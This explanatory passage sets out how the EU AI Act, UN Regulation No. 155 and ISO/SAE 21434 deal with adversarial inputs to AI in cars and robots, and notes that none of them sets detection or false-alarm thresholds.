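The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, addresses adversarial inputs by name. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their outputs. Their defences must include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

Article 15 of the EU AI Act does not apply directly to cars. Article 2 exempts products covered by the EU's vehicle-approval rules from most of the Act, and the European Commission only has to take requirements like those in Article 15 into account when it writes future vehicle rules. As adopted, the Act could apply directly to a robot arm if AI serves as a safety component and the machine needs an outside assessment. The original start date for such products was 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing it to August 2028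 at the latest.

For cars, the main text is UN Regulation No. 155 on cybersecurity, which the EU has applied to all new cars since July 2024. It requires manufacturers to assess the risks to each vehicle type and take measures to detect and prevent cyberattacks. Its list of threats includes manipulating the information a sensor collects, such as by holding a magnet near a gearbox sensor, but does not mention adversarial images. The standard ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, describes how to analyse threats throughout a vehicle's life without prescribing particular technologies. None of these texts sets a minimum detection rate, a maximum false alarm rate or a maximum delay for detecting adversarial inputs.
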